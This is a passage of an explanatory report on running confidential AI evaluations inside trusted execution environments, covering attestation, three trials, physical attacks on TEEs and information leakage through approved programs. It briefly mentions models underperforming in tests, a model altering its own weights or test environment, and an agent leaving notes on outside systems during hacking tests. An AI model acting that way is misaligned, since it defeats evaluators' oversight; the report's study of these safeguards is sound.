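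*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with a well-known puzzle about two millionaires who want to find out who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts a TEE with a short public program that takes in two numbers, outputs whose is larger and deletes both. Each millionaire checks that the TEE is running exactly that program before sending a number. In an evaluation, the two secrets are the model and the questions, and the program outputs a score.

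### One test from start to finish

Suppose the institute from the earlier example has 300 secret questions about biology and wants to put them to a developer's secret model. The two rent a machine from a cloud company, the operator. The chip maker takes no part in the test, but the other three depend on it. The maker burns a secret number into every chip, and the chip uses that number to derive a key for signing statements. The maker also publishes a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine chip. A maker that kept a copy of the secret number, or certified a fake chip, could forge the signed statements that the rest of the process relies on without the developer or the institute noticing.

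When the operator starts the machine, the processor computes a hash of the first piece of software. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the software. The first piece then hashes the next layer before handing over control, and each layer does the same, up through the operating system to the test program. The operator can still start other software, including a version rigged to copy the questions, but the hashes will then differ from the ones the two sides expect.

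The hashes cover only what the machine loads at startup. If the operating system accepts remote logins, an administrator could log in later and change the test program. Trask and colleagues therefore recommend an operating system with no keyboard, screen or remote login. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to one of the main TEEs, adds that code with a correct hash may still be incorrect.

The processor then signs a report containing the hashes. Each side has sent the processor a random number that must appear in the report, so the operator cannot reuse an old report. The report also contains a new public key, created inside the TEE, which each side uses to encrypt what it sends. Without that key, the operator could show both sides a valid report from one machine and send their data to another. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that the GPU, which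 does most of the computing for AI, has its own signing key. The two sides therefore rely on NVIDIA as well as on Intel or AMD.

A hash by itself shows the institute only that the machine is running some fixed piece of software, not what that software does. Both sides therefore build the software themselves from the published source code and compare the hash of their copy with the one in the report. This requires a reproducible build, which produces exactly the same file every time. The institute can also leave the rebuilding to others, since one honest outsider who gets a different hash is enough to expose a substitution. Either side could still try to hide a flaw in the source code.

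Outsiders cannot rebuild the lowest layers, such as the firmware of the chip's security processor, because the makers keep the source code secret. Trask and colleagues consider this tolerable, partly because every customer gets the same firmware, so an operator cannot use it to single out a victim. This is less reassuring if the chip maker is working with an intelligence service, because they could put the same hidden weakness in every chip and use it against one customer.

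The two sides release the keys to their data only at this point. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how this works for a model's owner. A small program inside the TEE sends the signed reports to a key server outside. A checking service compares them with a list of approved hashes, passing the GPU's report to NVIDIA if necessary. If everything matches, the program receives a token, which it exchanges for the decryption key. The developer and the institute would each want their own key server, because whoever runs the checks could approve a false report. Until they release the keys, either side can withdraw without having revealed anything.

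The weights and questions reach the machine encrypted, and the TEE decrypts them in protected memory. Encryption hides a file's contents but not its length, so the operator can estimate the model's size unless the developer pads the file. The TEE records the hash of the model it receives, but the institute can use this to detect a weaker substitute only if it knows which hash to expect. The institute could load a file that exploits a flaw in the program that reads it, and NVIDIA lists application flaws among the risks its design does not cover.

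While the test runs, the processor encrypts everything in the TEE's memory with a temporary key. The operator cannot read the data, but can observe how long each stage takes and how much power the machine uses, and can switch the machine off. A developer that hosts the machine can do the same, and might stop a test that seemed to be going badly. A public record of every test start would at least reveal that a test was missing.

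At the end of the evaluation, the TEE signs the score together with the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, so the operator cannot change the score and the developer cannot pass it off as another model's. The parties have to agree beforehand who receives the signed score, because a developer that received it alone could suppress a bad result.

The TEE then shuts down and the chip discards the temporary key, leaving only data that nobody can decrypt. This is much quicker than overwriting all the memory and drives, but both sides must trust the chip to discard the key.

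### Three trials

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried the procedure in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, which involved no real secrets. GPT-2, an old model with public weights, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology data set stood in for AISI's questions. The TEE combined an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100 in Microsoft's cloud.

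Each side first gave the other an invented version of its data, so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the originals. Both sides then read and signed the code, and the TEE ran it. With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. People spent the rest preparing and approving a very simple test. Some said afterwards they had seen too much technical detail and wanted something like the lock icon that a web browser shows for a secure connection.

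Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, extended the idea to people who later use a model. In their design, the TEE's signed statement goes into a public log, and users can check that the model answering them is the one that received the published score. They built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and ran 500 prompts from each of three public tests.

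The prototype ran in a TEE without a GPU and produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for a GPU without a TEE. The paper gives the prototype's cost as 21.7 times that of the GPU, but its prices of $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens imply about 48 times. Most of the difference came from the missing GPU, because the TEE only about doubled the cost of running on an ordinary processor.

Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the model because of the lack of memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on the GPU. It scored about the same outside the TEE, so the TEE did not cause the drop. But an evaluator who can only test a compressed model may underestimate the original.

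In November 2026 Trask, Messing and colleagues reported the first test in which both sides had real secrets to protect. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models, in a TEE with an Intel processor and a single H100 in Google's cloud. MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI tests, supplied questions about weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime from a reserve that no model had processed. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit organisation, encrypted the questions, decrypted the answers and graded them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used the same method to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

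Trask and colleagues put the loss of computing speed at under 5%, a figure they took from NVIDIA rather than measuring it themselves. They found that the main bottleneck was the human work of reaching legal agreements and reviewing code. This matches the 2024 rehearsal, in which there was much less to agree on.

The evaluators had to trust Google more than the ideal procedure would require. Google could not rebuild Gemini from open-source parts in time, so AVERI could not inspect or restrict all the code that handled its questions. The operating system's source code and expected hashes were public, but outsiders could not reproduce the builds because doing so required secret signing keys. A Google service also signed and checked the attestation report.

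A TEE protects its user only if the cloud company and the chip maker do not conspire against that user. In this test, Google was both the cloud company and the developer that was not supposed to see the questions. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement, which was still clearly better than sending the questions to Google's ordinary interface in plain text. An institute testing a rival state's model would need a different company to run the machine and check the report. Even then, the choice of hardware can reveal something about the model. If the whole of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on one H100, for example, its weights must fit in 80 gigabytes (GB).

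Trask and colleagues also speculate that TEEs could help contain a dangerous model during a hacking test. They suggest that if the model altered its own weights or its test environment, the hashes would stop matching and the machine would halt. This would require software that keeps measuring the system throughout the test, but NVIDIA describes attestation as typically happening once, at the start.

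All three trials were question-and-answer tests. Nobody retrained a model, read its activations or examined its weights. For the institute with the biology questions, such a test would keep the questions secret but would not reveal whether the model was refusing or underperforming. If each new experiment needed as much joint preparation as the one in 2024, 50 rounds of fine-tuning would take everyone more than 22 hours to prepare, not counting computing time.

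### From one GPU to a rack

The hardware now places fewer limits on what evaluators can do in a TEE. A single H100 cannot hold a model with hundreds of billions of weights, but NVIDIA has since extended TEE protection to much larger systems.

| NVIDIA system | Largest protected unit | Encrypted links between GPUs? |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200, standard mode | 1 GPU | Not applicable |
| H100 or H200, eight-GPU mode | 8 GPUs and 4 switches | No |
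| B200 or B300 | 8 GPUs | Yes |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 processors | Yes |

NVIDIA left out encryption between the GPUs in the H100's eight-GPU mode to make it faster. This matters little if the operator is a trustworthy cloud company, but someone able to tap the links could read the data passing over them. The B200 and later systems do not require this compromise.

Each B200 has about 183 GB of usable memory, according to Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Eight of them therefore hold

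8 × 183 GB ≈ 1.46 terabytes (TB)

The trillion-weight model from the earlier example, at 1 TB, would fit on one machine with some room to spare. The machine would not have enough memory to retrain all the weights, because the gradients need another 1 TB. The evaluator could instead train a small number of added weights, a common form of fine-tuning that needs much less memory, or use a larger system.

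The largest is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that NVIDIA lists as in full production. VentureBeat describes it as the first system of this size to protect processors, GPUs and the links between them together. With a system this large, the two sides have far more hardware to check. In a June talk at the CC Summit (2026), NVIDIA listed attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as a single trusted system among the new challenges.

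Running a model in a TEE slows it only slightly if the software is suitable. NVIDIA measured speed losses of 1.0% to 7.5% for a model with 397 billion weights on B300 chips. Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai found losses of about 1% to 3% on B200s with good settings and 30% to 40% with poor ones. Training on eight GPUs was 10% to 13% slower, entirely because of the encrypted traffic between them. An evaluator who fine-tunes a large model would probably see a similar slowdown.

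Protected mode might slow the model down more when an evaluator reads or changes activations. Every instruction to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in this mode. Commercial systems avoid most of this delay by recording a long series of instructions and sending it all at once. In Asad and Grunseid's synthetic test, each step took 1.04 times as long in protected mode with such a recording and 2.41 times as long without it. An evaluator who interrupts the model between layers would probably lose some of the benefit of recording. Copying activations off the GPU is less of a concern. The encrypted connection carries about 10 GB a second, so 1 TB would take 100 seconds.

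Speed and memory therefore do not rule out white-box evaluation in a TEE, at least on one machine. Asad and Grunseid did not test models spread over several machines. OpenMined's team warned in 2024 that such clusters might leak information about a model through the timing of messages between GPUs.

On 21 October 2026, NVIDIA also launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets AI developers run their models on dedicated servers owned by other companies (Sina, *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据*, 2026). According to NVIDIA, the developer operates and verifies the system, and the servers' owner cannot see inside it. This would suit a developer that had to bring its weights into a building it did not own. It would not protect an evaluator's questions from the developer, so the evaluator would still need some control over the software.

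### What a TEE cannot withstand

Asad and Grunseid assumed the hardware was secure and measured only its cost. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University had shown that someone with physical access to a machine could extract secrets from the latest TEEs in Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek reported that the attack also defeated GPU attestation, because NVIDIA's GPUs rely on those processors for part of their own protection.

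The attack does not require a state's resources. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of such attacks at under $1,000, and *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) says this one takes three minutes. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which the machine's owner normally has.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that on some processors the attacker can then steal the key that signs attestation reports. A developer with such a key could run the institute's test on a machine whose memory it can read, while sending a valid report that the approved software is running in a genuine TEE. The institute would then release its questions, and the developer could read them and make up the score.

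The chip makers do not promise protection against physical attacks of this type. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the findings do not change its position that these attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. NVIDIA's list of risks outside its design includes operators who switch machines off but does not mention physical attacks. A full fix would require changing the processors, and in 2026 Sakurai considered it unrealistic to wait for that.

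*AMD SEV-SNP* argues that the attacks confirm what the makers had always said, that customers must trust whoever physically hosts the machine not to tamper with it. This is a fair defence of the product, since a cloud company has little reason to break open its own servers. But needing that trust means a developer can't keep the machine in its own building and rely on attestation to convince the evaluator, which would be the most convenient arrangement for the developer.

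*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that researchers extracted the root secret of an older AMD server processor using software alone, without physical access to the machine. NVIDIA supports that generation of processors for protected GPU work, so the two sides should agree on which chips to accept as well as which software.

They also have to trust the chip makers. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American. A British institute testing an American model might not mind that, but if a Chinese institute tested the same model, the US government might be able to order the chip makers, the cloud company and the developer to cooperate. The institute would then have nobody independent to rely on. A Chinese developer would have the same worry about its weights if an American institute tested its model on these chips.

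### Why the location matters

An attestation report identifies the software and the chip but not the machine's location. To add that information, Rezabek and colleagues combine the TEE's report with evidence from a second security chip, which the company that runs the data centre has certified. They treat the data centre as a "mutually trusted third party", arguing that a cloud company that attacked its own machines would lose more through damage to its reputation than it could gain. This is plausible for commercial customers, but a data centre that belongs to the developer is not a third party, and a government can order a cloud company to carry out an attack regardless of the damage to its reputation.

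Sakurai proposes a simpler method, in which the organisation installing a machine reads the processor's unique identity number and signs a certificate for it. Anyone who receives an attestation report checks that the number in the report matches a certificate. An attacker cannot bypass this check with a stolen signing key, because the chip maker's certificate ties each key to the processor it came from. The check adds about five milliseconds. The organisation can cancel a certificate when it sells a machine or suspects tampering, without waiting for the chip maker.

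This method assumes that the organisation guards its machines well and that nobody has tampered with them before delivery. A mutually trusted data centre would give both sides better grounds for that assumption. The developer and the evaluator could inspect each machine on arrival and both sign a certificate for its processor. The developer would then release its weights, and the evaluator its questions, only to processors with both signatures. After a repair, both sides would inspect the machine and sign again.

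Joint guards cover the main weakness of TEEs, which is physical tampering by whoever controls the building. A side that owns the building can spend unlimited time alone with the machine, but the TEE's maker assumes that the owner won't tamper with it. In a jointly guarded building, a bribed technician would have to break a seal and tamper with the hardware in view of the other side's guards and cameras. Tampering can take as little as three minutes, so the guards would have to watch every repair rather than inspect the machine afterwards.

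Guards can see someone open a machine, but they are unlikely to notice an administrator copying files through an ordinary maintenance account. With a TEE, such an account gives no access to the weights or the questions, so the facility can employ people to keep its computers running without trusting each of them with the secrets.

Guards cannot help if the chip already has a hidden flaw when it arrives. The parties could run the test on TEEs from different makers and accept the score only if all of them agree. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely, since every TEE holds the secrets and a single broken one can reveal them. Suppose that each of three TEEs has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can exploit, and that the flaws are independent:

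chance that all three are flawed = 0.05³ ≈ 0.01%

chance that at least one is flawed = 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

With only one TEE, both chances would be 5%. The real chance of a false result would be higher than 0.01%, because different makers' chips can share a weakness, as Intel's and AMD's did in 2025.

A flawed TEE is less dangerous in a guarded building, because stolen data would still have to leave the building. The parties could use chips from several manufacturers to prevent false scores, much as in Cankaya's evaluation area, and rely on the building's security to keep the weights inside.

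If the two sides approve a program they should have rejected, neither the guards nor the TEE can protect them. For example, if the program releases the model's full answers and one of them describes how the developer trained the model, the TEE will sign that answer and send it out.

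## Why is it hard to specify approved code and permitted information flows?

Attestation shows the developer and the evaluator which program is running in a trusted execution environment (TEE), but they have to work out for themselves whether that program is harmless. Trask and colleagues warn that if a TEE runs code one side cannot inspect, the code might copy out that side's data. The attestation report would still be valid. Similarly, Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) explain in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* that access controls such as file permissions determine which programs may read a file, but not what a program does with the contents afterwards. A key server that releases a model's weights to an approved program also doesn't control what the program then does with them.

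### One approval or two hundred

With a fixed set of questions, such as the institute's 300 on biology, the two sides need to examine the code only once and can then reuse it for the next model.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model's activations show when it is lying. The evaluator prepares some honest statements and some false ones, and has the model produce them. A program records the activations from one layer and fits a probe to separate the lies from the honest statements. It then tests the probe on 1,000 new statements and releases the share classified correctly to three decimals, such as 0.871.

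The evaluator can't conclude much from that number alone. The probe may have picked up something that merely tends to accompany lies, like the double negatives that misled the blue team in Taylor and colleagues' contest. So the evaluator rewrites the statements and runs the test again, then tries another layer and a different kind of probe. Each program depends on the last result, so the evaluator cannot write them all in advance for the developer to approve. A thorough investigation might take 200 runs. At the pace of OpenMined's 2024 rehearsal, preparing and approving them would take about 90 hours of staff time.

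### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The program might do its job badly, which the customer can see from the output, or it might pass the data to the program's owner, usually without leaving evidence. In an evaluation, both sides are in the customer's position, because the evaluator's program reads the developer's activations and the developer's software reads the evaluator's questions.

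Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem, and listed the routes he could think of. The program could keep the data until its owner next ran the program, write it to a file that the owner could read, or send the owner a message. It could lock and unlock a file in a pattern that another program could detect, or vary how heavily it loaded the computer. The bill could also carry information, because the program's owner has to receive a copy. This could still happen in Trask and colleagues' procedure, where one side starts the TEE and pays for it. If the cloud company charges by the minute, that side can tell from the bill how long the programs ran.

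Lampson concluded that a confined program must keep no memory from one use to the next to prevent these leaks. The same restrictions must apply to every program it calls, unless the customer trusts that program. The customer must also be able to determine anything the program could use as a signal, such as the amount of the bill or the running time.

AI evaluations don't fit these conditions well. A probe program calls large third-party libraries, and the two sides have to trust or restrict all of that code. A series of fine-tuning experiments has to keep state between rounds, because each round may start from the model the previous round produced.

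Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every route by which information could leak from a system of even moderate complexity. If the customer could accept some leakage, an easier option was to limit how much information the hidden routes could carry. Similarly, a mutually trusted data centre lets inspectors run whatever they like inside but restricts what leaves the building.

### Why a useful test has to leak

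The strictest rule the parties could adopt is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined in *Security Policies and Security Models*. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. One could check this by deleting all the first group's commands from the record and replaying the rest, after which the second group should see exactly what it saw before. According to SRI, the research institute where Goguen and Meseguer worked, the theory became a formal basis for military systems that hold data at several levels of secrecy.

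Applied to a single program, the rule means that changing the secret input must never change the public output:

output(secret A) = output(secret B), for every possible A and B

In the probe test, the developer's secret is the model. A program that obeyed the rule would release the same accuracy for every model, whether or not the model's activations revealed when it was lying, so the evaluator would learn nothing. Even a password check breaks the rule, because a failed login shows that the guess was wrong. Smith (2011) accepts in *Quantifying information flow using min-entropy* that practical systems cannot avoid small leaks.

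The parties therefore need to allow a deliberate exception, which computer scientists call declassification. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, give the example of releasing the average of a secret list of salaries. They sort the rules for such exceptions by what information the system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when.

For the probe, the parties might agree to release a single accuracy figure to three decimal places. Only the scoring step may release it, to prevent leaks through logs, and it must do so at a fixed time after the run begins. Deciding who controls the release is harder, because the evaluator chooses the statements and writes the program, so it can influence what the accuracy figure reveals.

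A rule that leaves out one of these points can fail completely. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a policy that lets a system release up to four digits of a credit card number with each purchase. If an attacker can choose which digits, four purchases reveal all 16.

A dishonest evaluator could misuse the probe in a similar way. The program has the correct labels for all 1,000 statements, so it can produce any accuracy. If the model has 100 layers, the program could count them and misclassify exactly 100 statements. It would then release 0.900, which is in the approved form and is the true accuracy of its classifications. The evaluator would subtract 900 from 1,000 to get the number of layers.

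### Ten bits at a time

If some leakage is unavoidable, the parties can try to measure it. This is the aim of quantitative information flow, in which noninterference is the special case of a limit of zero, as in *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (2011). A theorem in *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) gives the most that a program can leak as the logarithm of the number of different outputs it can produce. The probe can classify any number of statements from 0 to 1,000 correctly, so there are 1,001 possible outputs:

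log₂ 1,001 ≈ 9.97 bits per run

200 runs × 9.97 bits ≈ 1,993 bits

That is about 250 bytes, far too little to steal the weights. But five or six runs could carry the most basic details of the architecture, which take up less than 50 bits. The remaining runs could carry nearly 100 more facts about it at 20 bits each.

An honest probe would reveal much less about the architecture. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) makes a similar point about passwords. Checking a guess against a random 64-bit password can leak at most one bit, but because nearly every guess is wrong, it leaks only about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average. The developer still has to plan for the maximum leak, because an accuracy of 0.900 looks the same whether the probe is honest or rigged.

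*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains that averages are unsuitable when an attacker sees only one or a few outputs. For example, a program might reveal a complete 50-bit description of the architecture in one run out of 100 and nothing useful in the other 99. It leaks only about half a bit per run on average, even though one run reveals the whole description. Smith therefore measured how much an output improves an attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. By that measure, one accuracy score can multiply the evaluator's chance by at most 1,001.

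The evaluator also chooses each run after seeing the last result. Boreale and Pampaloni, in *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries*, found that choosing questions this way does not increase the total an attacker can eventually learn, but can let the attacker learn it in fewer steps. Suppose the secret is a number from 1 to 1,024 and the attacker may ask only whether it is larger than some value. Ten questions are enough if each one halves the remaining range, while a list written in advance would need 1,023. Restricting an evaluator to simple comparisons therefore protects the developer much less if the evaluator can choose each comparison after seeing the last result.

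Approving each run separately does not limit how much the evaluator learns across all the runs. Someone can use facts they are allowed to know to work out one they are not. This is called the aggregation problem, and Goguen and Meseguer left it outside their theory. The parties need a limit for the whole investigation as well as for each run. But if the developer wants to be certain of protecting even the basic architecture, it has to stop the evaluator after a handful of runs, long before the investigation is finished.

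### Errors and running time

The count of 1,001 outputs assumes that the program always finishes and that the evaluator sees only the accuracy. Programs often fail, and an error message is also an output. If the evaluator wrongly assumes that the layer produces 8,192 numbers, a typical error message would report that 8,192 does not match 16,384, which reveals the layer's width. Replacing such messages with 20 numbered error codes would limit the program to 1,021 possible outputs, which is still about 10 bits.

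When a program fails can reveal a secret even if the error message does not. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) describes a program that repeatedly adds a secret number to a running total and publicly records the number of additions. Eventually the total becomes too large for the computer to store, and the program stops. If the limit is 1,000,000 and the last count is 40, the secret number is about 25,000. An evaluator could similarly give a model larger and larger batches of text until the machine ran out of memory, then estimate the model's size from the last batch that fitted.

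Running time can carry more information than the accuracy. If runs last up to an hour and the evaluator can see when each one ends, to the nearest second, there are 3,600 possible times:

log₂ (1,001 × 3,600) ≈ 21.8 bits per run

Over 200 runs this comes to about 4,360 bits, more than twice the earlier total. The parties could close this route by releasing every result exactly one hour after the run starts, much as Lampson suggested slowing programs down to an agreed pace. Run one after another, the 200 runs would then take more than eight days, even if each needed only a minute of computing.

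Sabelfeld and Myers also list power use, random variation in results and the exhaustion of shared memory or disk space as possible signals. They point out that whether a system protects a secret depends on what an attacker can observe. Before the parties can write rules for permitted information flows, they therefore have to list everything each side can observe, including the bill, the machine's status light and how long the other side waits before making its next request.

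### Why software cannot approve every program

Reading 200 programs is slow. Software could check them for leaks, but Denning and Denning showed that no procedure can give the right answer for every program. For example, a program might output 0 if a certain calculation on the secret ever finishes. To decide whether the output depends on the secret, the checker has to determine whether the calculation finishes, which is the halting problem and has no general solution.

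Even basic programs that handle only true and false values are hard to check. According to *Quantitative Information Flow* (2010), checking them for noninterference is as hard as proving that a logical formula can never be true. No known method does this quickly for every large formula.

Practical checkers therefore reject some safe programs to avoid approving unsafe ones. Denning and Denning's method assigns each piece of data a secrecy level and tracks the data through the program. It can catch indirect leaks that a human reader might miss. For example, suppose x is a secret number, either 0 or 1. A program sets y to 1, then changes y to 0 if x is 0. It never copies x, but y always ends up equal to x. The evaluator's program could similarly leak whether the model has more than 80 layers by flipping one classification if it does. The accuracy would then be 0.870 instead of 0.871, although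 no line outputs the number of layers.

The method catches such leaks but also rejects some safe programs, such as one in which the offending line can never run. Sabelfeld and Myers describe a related problem called label creep in systems that track secrecy while a program runs. Anything computed from a secret is marked secret, and so is anything computed from that result, until the system treats almost every result as too sensitive to release. In the probe test, the accuracy depends on the model's activations, so a strict checker would block it. If the parties make an exception for the accuracy, a checker that only verifies that nothing else is released will also approve the rigged program that releases 0.900.

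A successful trial run doesn't prove that a program is safe either, because secrecy depends on everything the program could do. A program could behave perfectly on the mock model that the developer supplies for writing tests, but contain a few lines that run only when it detects the real model.

The parties also cannot use mathematics to decide what to protect. Goguen and Meseguer divide the work into four stages: deciding what security is needed, stating it as a formal requirement, building a model of the system, and proving that the model meets the requirement. Only the last stage is purely mathematical. The developer and evaluator may disagree at the first stage. For instance, the developer may consider the width of its model's layers a secret, while the evaluator's programmers want to know it to write a working probe.

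### From probes to agents

Trask and colleagues say that many evaluators require direct access to the weights for tests such as probing and steering. Usually only evaluators with close ties to the developer get that access. Other evaluators would need rules for each kind of test, and the rules become harder to write as the tests become more ambitious.

Even a probe can produce more than an accuracy score. If the evaluator keeps the fitted probe for later use, it takes away 16,384 numbers, one for each activation in the layer, and their count reveals the layer's width.

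In a steering test, the evaluator might push the activations in the direction that the probe associates with honesty, then check whether the model becomes more candid. The evaluator will want to read the model's answers. A hundred answers of 200 tokens each, at two bytes per token, come to 40,000 bytes, or 320,000 bits, which is 160 times as much as all 200 accuracies. The developer would also have to approve the answers' release before anyone had seen them.

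The parties could release only a grade for each answer, but grading open-ended answers well usually takes another AI model. They could check that model's hash to confirm that it was the right one, but they could not tell from its weights how it would treat an unusual answer.

Fine-tuning the developer's model on the evaluator's examples changes its weights, so the new model contains secrets from both sides. The developer might be able to recover some of the examples if it kept the new model, and the evaluator would have a copy of the developer's model if it took the new one out of the data centre. The parties therefore have to agree on where the program may save copies, which copies the next round may use and when to delete them all.

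The training log needs a rule too. Training programs normally report the loss, a number that falls as the model learns the examples. A loss between 0 and 10, reported to four decimals, has 100,001 possible values. Reporting it after each of 16 training steps, the most that Che and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks used, could therefore release

16 × log₂ 100,001 ≈ 266 bits

That is as much as 26 probe runs, from a log that most programmers would leave switched on without a second thought.

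An AI agent that uses outside tools is the hardest case, because it writes its own commands during the test. The parties can approve the software that runs the agent and restrict what it may do, but they cannot read all the commands beforehand. If it can search the web, every search sends text to another company. Even if the agent may use only 26 letters and spaces, one search of 100 characters can carry

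100 × log₂ 27 ≈ 475 bits

Lampson's rules also exclude a search company as a recipient, because the parties can neither confine its programs nor be sure that it will keep their secrets. Anything the company stores remains there after the parties have wiped every machine in the facility. An agent can also leave notes on outside systems, as one did in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, which can defeat the rule that a program must keep no memory.

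| What the parties must specify | Probe | Steering | Fine-tuning | Agent with outside tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The program that records activations, fits the probe and scores it | The program that changes the activations, and the grader | The training program, its settings and the test that follows | The agent's software, its tools and limits on the commands it writes |
| Data | The statements, their labels and the layers it may read | The prompts, and the direction and size of the change | The training examples and which weights may change | The task, files and passwords, and what may come in from outside |
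| Outputs | The accuracy, error codes and finishing time | The answers or their grades, errors and finishing time | Test scores, sample answers, the training log, errors and finishing time | The final result, and every request the agent sends out, including its timing |
| Stored state | Recorded activations and the fitted probe | Steering directions and saved answers | Changed weights and saved copies from each round | The agent's notes and files, and anything it leaves on outside systems |
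| Recipients | Who sees the accuracy, and whether anyone may keep the probe | Who may read the answers | Who sees the scores; normally nobody may take the changed model | Who sees the result, and which outside services the agent may contact |

### When the code is secret too

In Trask and colleagues' puzzle, both millionaires can read the whole program because only their bank balances are secret. In an evaluation, either party's code may also contain trade secrets. The developer supplies the inference code, which runs the model, and the evaluator often supplies code that carries out the test and analyses the results.

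The evaluator needs to know that the inference code will not copy its questions. If its staff read the code to check, they will probably see the number and size of the model's layers. There would then be little point in worrying about whether 200 accuracies could reveal the same facts. If they do not read it, they have to take the developer's word that their questions are safe, as AVERI partly did when it tested Gemini. Trask and colleagues suggest hiding only the sensitive parts of the code and restricting what those parts can do, but the parties would still have to agree on the restrictions.

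The evaluator's code can reveal its methods. The probe program shows which layers the evaluator examines and how it tries to recognise a lie. A developer that knew this could train its next model until the probe stopped working. Encrypting the statements hides their wording but not the evaluator's method.

A series of programs reveals more than any one of them. If the evaluator runs a hacking test and then immediately asks to fine-tune the model on a few worked answers, the developer can guess that the score was suspiciously low and that the evaluator is looking for a hidden ability. If the evaluator then stops testing for hacking, the developer may conclude that the fine-tuning did not uncover it. The developer can learn all this from the approval requests, even if only the evaluator sees the results.

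### Approval as a veto

In Trask and colleagues' procedure, code runs only after both sides have approved it. Each side needs this veto to protect its own secrets, but the developer can also use it to block a test that might go badly. For example, it could reject a fine-tuning run by claiming that the answers might reveal its training methods. The evaluator cannot easily tell whether the concern is genuine, because it is not allowed to see those methods. It might be allowed to report the refusal, but the public would still not know what the test would have found.

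The developer could get the same result by reviewing programs slowly. Charnock and colleagues' first two access levels give evaluators at least 20 business days. If the developer spends one day reviewing each program, the evaluator completes about 20 runs in 20 days instead of 200, even though the developer refuses none of them. A careful review of unfamiliar code can easily take a day, so the evaluator would struggle to show that the delay was deliberate.

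Approving only some of the evaluator's code could be worse than refusing all of it, because the results could mislead the evaluator. Suppose the developer knows its model's lies are easiest to detect in layer 50. It could claim that this layer contains a trade secret and approve probes for all the others. The evaluator would receive genuine, signed accuracies of around 0.5, which is no better than guessing if half the statements are lies. It might then conclude that the activations contain no sign of deception.

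If the developer rejects a test, the evaluator can argue for it, but to argue well it has to explain what it suspects and how the test would confirm it. A company's evaluator might be able to explain this in confidence to an independent reviewer. If the institute in the biological weapons example had to persuade a rival government, it would have to reveal which dangerous ability it was looking for and why the earlier tests had missed it.

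## How can the approval burden be reduced?

Most of the 200 programs in the probe investigation would differ only slightly, because the evaluator mostly changes the layer, the statements or a setting. Reviewing each one from the beginning wastes time. *Meeting notes from 10/13/2022* (2022) describes a plan involving OpenMined to replace manual review of every request with rules that would check submitted code automatically and limit what the results could reveal about private data. Four years later, legal agreements and code review were still the main bottleneck in the Gemini test.

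### A menu of approved tests

The two sides can agree on a set of programs once and let the evaluator run any of them without asking again. OpenMined's *Syft Reviewer Allowlist* describes software that checks for waiting jobs every second and approves any that exactly match code a reviewer has approved before. The software can also approve every job from a trusted sender, but two rivals would have to switch that option off.

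If a program must exactly match the approved version, changing "layer 50" to "layer 51" requires a new approval. The parties can avoid this by approving a program with blanks for the evaluator to fill in. For example, if the evaluator can choose any of 100 layers and any of three kinds of probe, one review covers all 300 combinations, and the evaluator can use each with any statements they supply.

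They then have to check that none of the choices causes a leak. If the evaluator can type in any layer number, a request for layer 101 fails on a model with 100 layers. Seven well-chosen requests would reveal the layer count of any model with up to 128 layers. A safer menu would let the evaluator ask for a relative position, such as halfway through the model.

A menu of pre-approved tests works for question sets, standard probes and fine-tuning with a fixed training program. Companies that let customers fine-tune commercial models already offer something similar on large models, although these companies can read the customers' training examples. A menu cannot include tests that nobody has thought of yet, and the developer can train its next model to do well on the listed tests.

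Code approved by mistake also stays on the menu. PySyft, the OpenMined software that both Trask trials used to manage approvals, once relied almost completely on the reviewer to stop harmful code. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), versions up to 0.9.5 did not check submitted code for dangerous operations, such as opening files, and ran approved code on the server without proper isolation. The Gemini test used a later version.

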